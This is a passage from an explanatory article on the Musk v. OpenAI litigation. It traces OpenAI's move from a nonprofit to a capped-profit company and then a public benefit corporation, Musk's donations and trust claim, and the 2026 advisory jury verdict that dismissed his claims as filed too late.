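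On 6 November, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. If they did, he wrote, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

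These notes are the best evidence for Musk's side, since Brockman wrote them for himself and had no reason to make himself look worse than he was. They show that Brockman wanted money as well as freedom from Musk, and that he knew the assurances given to Musk might mislead him. But they record one man changing his mind over several weeks, and OpenAI did not become a b-corp three months later. They also date from 2017, so they are little evidence of what anyone had promised in 2015.

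### Musk's departure

By January 2018 the founders had considered selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, and Musk had refused to support the idea. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to greatly expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. At some point he also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Tesla's money would then have funded OpenAI, and Musk would have gained the control he had failed to get in September.

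Brockman replied that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed increasing the staff from about 100 to 900 in two years.

Musk resigned from the board on 20 February. He told staff that OpenAI should pursue whatever path could raise billions of dollars a year, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. On 26 December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

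### The capped-profit company of 2019

Eleven weeks later, on 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn a limited return from it. Anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

The nonprofit's main power was its control of the subsidiary, which let its directors put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns. According to a draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI published, the board could even "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

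The limit on profits was much looser than the word "capped" suggests. According to the court's order, the nonprofit would receive a share of the remaining returns only after investors and employees had received a total "north of $250 billion". Microsoft's own limits were as follows:

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
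| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

The last limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years.

The directors used their control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Sutskever was among those who voted to remove him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. In 2017 Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they had disagreed. The events of 2023 suggest that he was right about the staff as a group. The nonprofit had legal power over the company, but that power had little effect once the staff refused to accept its decision.

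### The public benefit corporation of 2025

Altman had discussed with Microsoft removing the nonprofit "from formal control" as early as February 2022. OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2024, then reversed it in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 28 October 2025 it turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the nonprofit would still control.

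The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It appoints and can dismiss the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, which is close to the rule Altman proposed for the bylaws in 2015. The arrangement also has a weakness similar to that rule's, because at first nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

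The financial change is easier to state exactly. Under the old arrangement the nonprofit got nothing until the others had received their limit, and everything after that. Under the new one it gets a fixed share from the start. If C is the total limit and s the nonprofit's share, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once total returns pass

C ÷ (1 − s)

With a limit of $250 billion and a share of 26 percent, the nonprofit would get the same amount under the old and new rules if OpenAI paid out about $338 billion. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rules and $52 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $750 billion under the old rules and $260 billion under the new ones. These figures are only a guide, because the real limits were higher than $250 billion and some were rising, and the nonprofit's share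 will fall if the company issues more shares. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the case where OpenAI builds AGI and becomes enormously profitable, which is also where the old limit mattered most.

### How much Musk gave

Reports of Musk's donations range from $38 million to $45 million. The lower figure is the most reliable because the judge gave it with a breakdown in the order and treated it as undisputed. Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020, and made quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. A total of about $38 million implies about five of these quarterly gifts.

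Earlier in the case, Musk's lawyer gave a higher figure of "about $45 million" up to 2018, according to Fortune (2025). Courthouse News also gives $45 million. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk, which is compatible with $38 million. Later gifts cannot explain the difference, because the court's smaller total covers two more years. Musk's side may have counted non-cash contributions, which OpenAI's lawyers treated separately, but this is a guess.

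On either figure, Musk gave less than 5 percent of the $1 billion the founders announced in 2015. OpenAI's 2024 statement put the other donors' gifts at more than $90 million. This leaves roughly $870 million that Musk had promised to cover if nobody else did. In his defence, the founders had said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the first few years. But the missing money would have paid dozens of times over for the processors Sutskever wanted in July 2017, though it would not have covered the billions he expected to need later.

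### Whether the gifts created a trust

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, claiming that it held his donations in a charitable trust and had broken the trust's terms. Donors normally have no say in how a charity spends their donations. But if a donation creates a trust, the charity must use the money for a particular purpose, and a court can enforce this. The U.S. District Court's order lists three requirements for such a trust: the donor must have shown an intention to create it, it must contain property, and it must have a charitable purpose.

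Musk said he gave OpenAI money on the condition that it be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk first asked the judge to stop OpenAI's conversion until the case was over. At a hearing in February 2025, she called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust".

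On 4 March she refused the request. Courthouse News reported that she had found only emails, not a contract or gift document. She did not accept OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of commitments to Musk. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the emails "highly suggestive" but did not think they justified an order before trial. Whether a trust existed was "a toss-up". Fortune (2025) predicted that the whole case would depend on this question.

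The ruling was only a partial victory for OpenAI. The judge agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when a nonprofit uses the public's money to become a for-profit company, as Local News Matters reported, and she offered an early trial on that part of the case. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that she had signalled the claim could succeed if someone with a clear right to sue brought it.

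OpenAI then tried to end the case without a trial. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had not given the money to OpenAI directly. He had paid part of it through Y Combinator's nonprofit arm and part through donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose donors can recommend grants but no longer own the money. OpenAI also argued that no trust existed and that he had filed several of his claims too late.

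The judge rejected the motion in January 2026. She cited a case in which a court let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles, failed to hire anyone qualified for a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded. The case supports Musk's right to sue, but he lacked terms like that donor's, which set out what the professor was to do and which medical school would get the money if the university did not comply.

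Musk's claims of fraud and unjust enrichment also survived, as did a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

### The evidence about what was promised

The trial opened on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* quotes his testimony that if it was "okay to loot a charity", "charitable giving in America will be destroyed". OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own AI company, xAI. He would not have received the money himself, but xAI would have gained a great deal if a competitor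 had lost its leaders.

The main witnesses had a lot at stake, so what they wrote at the time is better evidence than their testimony. Those documents support Musk on one of his two terms but offer much weaker support on the other.

OpenAI's founding documents promised that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person", but it is harder to decide whether OpenAI broke this promise. The nonprofit still exists and appoints the company's directors. But it transferred its staff and nearly all its inventions to the company, and Brockman had thought about making his first billion dollars while helping to plan the change. Someone who donated in 2016 might reasonably object that by 2019 the nonprofit had hardly any employees or inventions of its own.

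In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". He could not imagine that they had paid to gather researchers who would then build "a closed, for profit thing". Scott had no reason to help Musk, so his surprise is good evidence of how the arrangement looked to an informed outsider, though not that the donations came with a binding condition. OpenAI's trial lawyers told The American Lawyer (2026) that Microsoft had looked into OpenAI carefully before investing and had found no conditions on Musk's gifts. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption did not mention any agreement with him either.

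The promise to share the technology was weaker from the start. The founding documents state only that OpenAI would "seek to" open-source it, and Musk agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI could become less open.

Musk set out his clearest written condition in an email of 20 September 2017, in which he refused to give more unless the others stayed with the nonprofit. By then he had already given most of his $38 million. He paid just under $10 million after leaving the board, all of it for the offices. The email would better support a claim about those later payments than one about the whole $38 million. He sent it at the end of six weeks of trying to get control of a for-profit version of OpenAI, so it does not show that he objected to a for-profit in principle.

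In her January order, the judge described Musk as insisting throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but the law required her at that stage to read the evidence in the way most favourable to him. The description is hard to reconcile with the company his wealth manager had registered, and in March 2025 she had noted signs that he himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

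OpenAI selected emails that made Musk look hungry for control, and Musk's lawyers used Brockman's notes to make the other founders look greedy. Together, the documents suggest that by autumn 2017 all four founders were willing to have a for-profit company on the right terms and disagreed mainly about who would run it.

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to disagree, but she accepted its finding the same day and dismissed Musk's claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to The Ringer (2026).

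Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the jurors first had to decide whether the trust claim was filed too late. They found that it was, so they followed the instructions on the verdict form and skipped the questions about whether anyone had breached a trust. They did the same for the unjust enrichment claim. Fortune (2026) also reported that the jury had not ruled on the merits. The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI's change of structure was lawful or that Musk's gifts came without conditions.

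The law limits how long people can wait to sue. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for Musk's first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

Musk had some warning of the for-profit company, OpenAI LP. Altman sent him its proposed terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk's only response was to ask OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment for the offices that month, 18 months after OpenAI announced the for-profit company.

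Some facts supported Musk's side. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him either how high the profit limit was or that OpenAI had moved nearly everything out of the nonprofit. Microsoft's largest investment came in 2023, well after all three dates. If the real breach was gradual, it is hard to say when he should have sued.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". Time limits do serve a purpose, partly because memories fade and papers go missing, and much of this case concerned conversations from ten years before. But Musk was right that the result left the main question unanswered. Philanthropy Roundtable, which represents donors, complained that donors still did not know whether emails and conversations between individuals could bind a charity as a formal gift agreement does.

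### The appeal

On the day of the verdict, Musk promised to appeal, but a losing party usually has to wait until the whole case is over. The judge had split the case in two, and the second part, mostly claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, was still open. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first part so that he could appeal immediately. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. The xAI appeal against OpenAI that some reports described that summer was in a different case, about trade secrets.

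If Musk appeals, the jurors' unanimity may matter little, because the appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, although using a jury can make the outcome seem more legitimate.

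She has already expressed doubt about the competition claims, given the "fierce competition" between AI companies. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. MLex (2026) reported that the mediation covers every claim without a final judgment, which would still include the claims about the nonprofit. A settlement could end the dispute before any court rules on what the founders owed the people who funded OpenAI.
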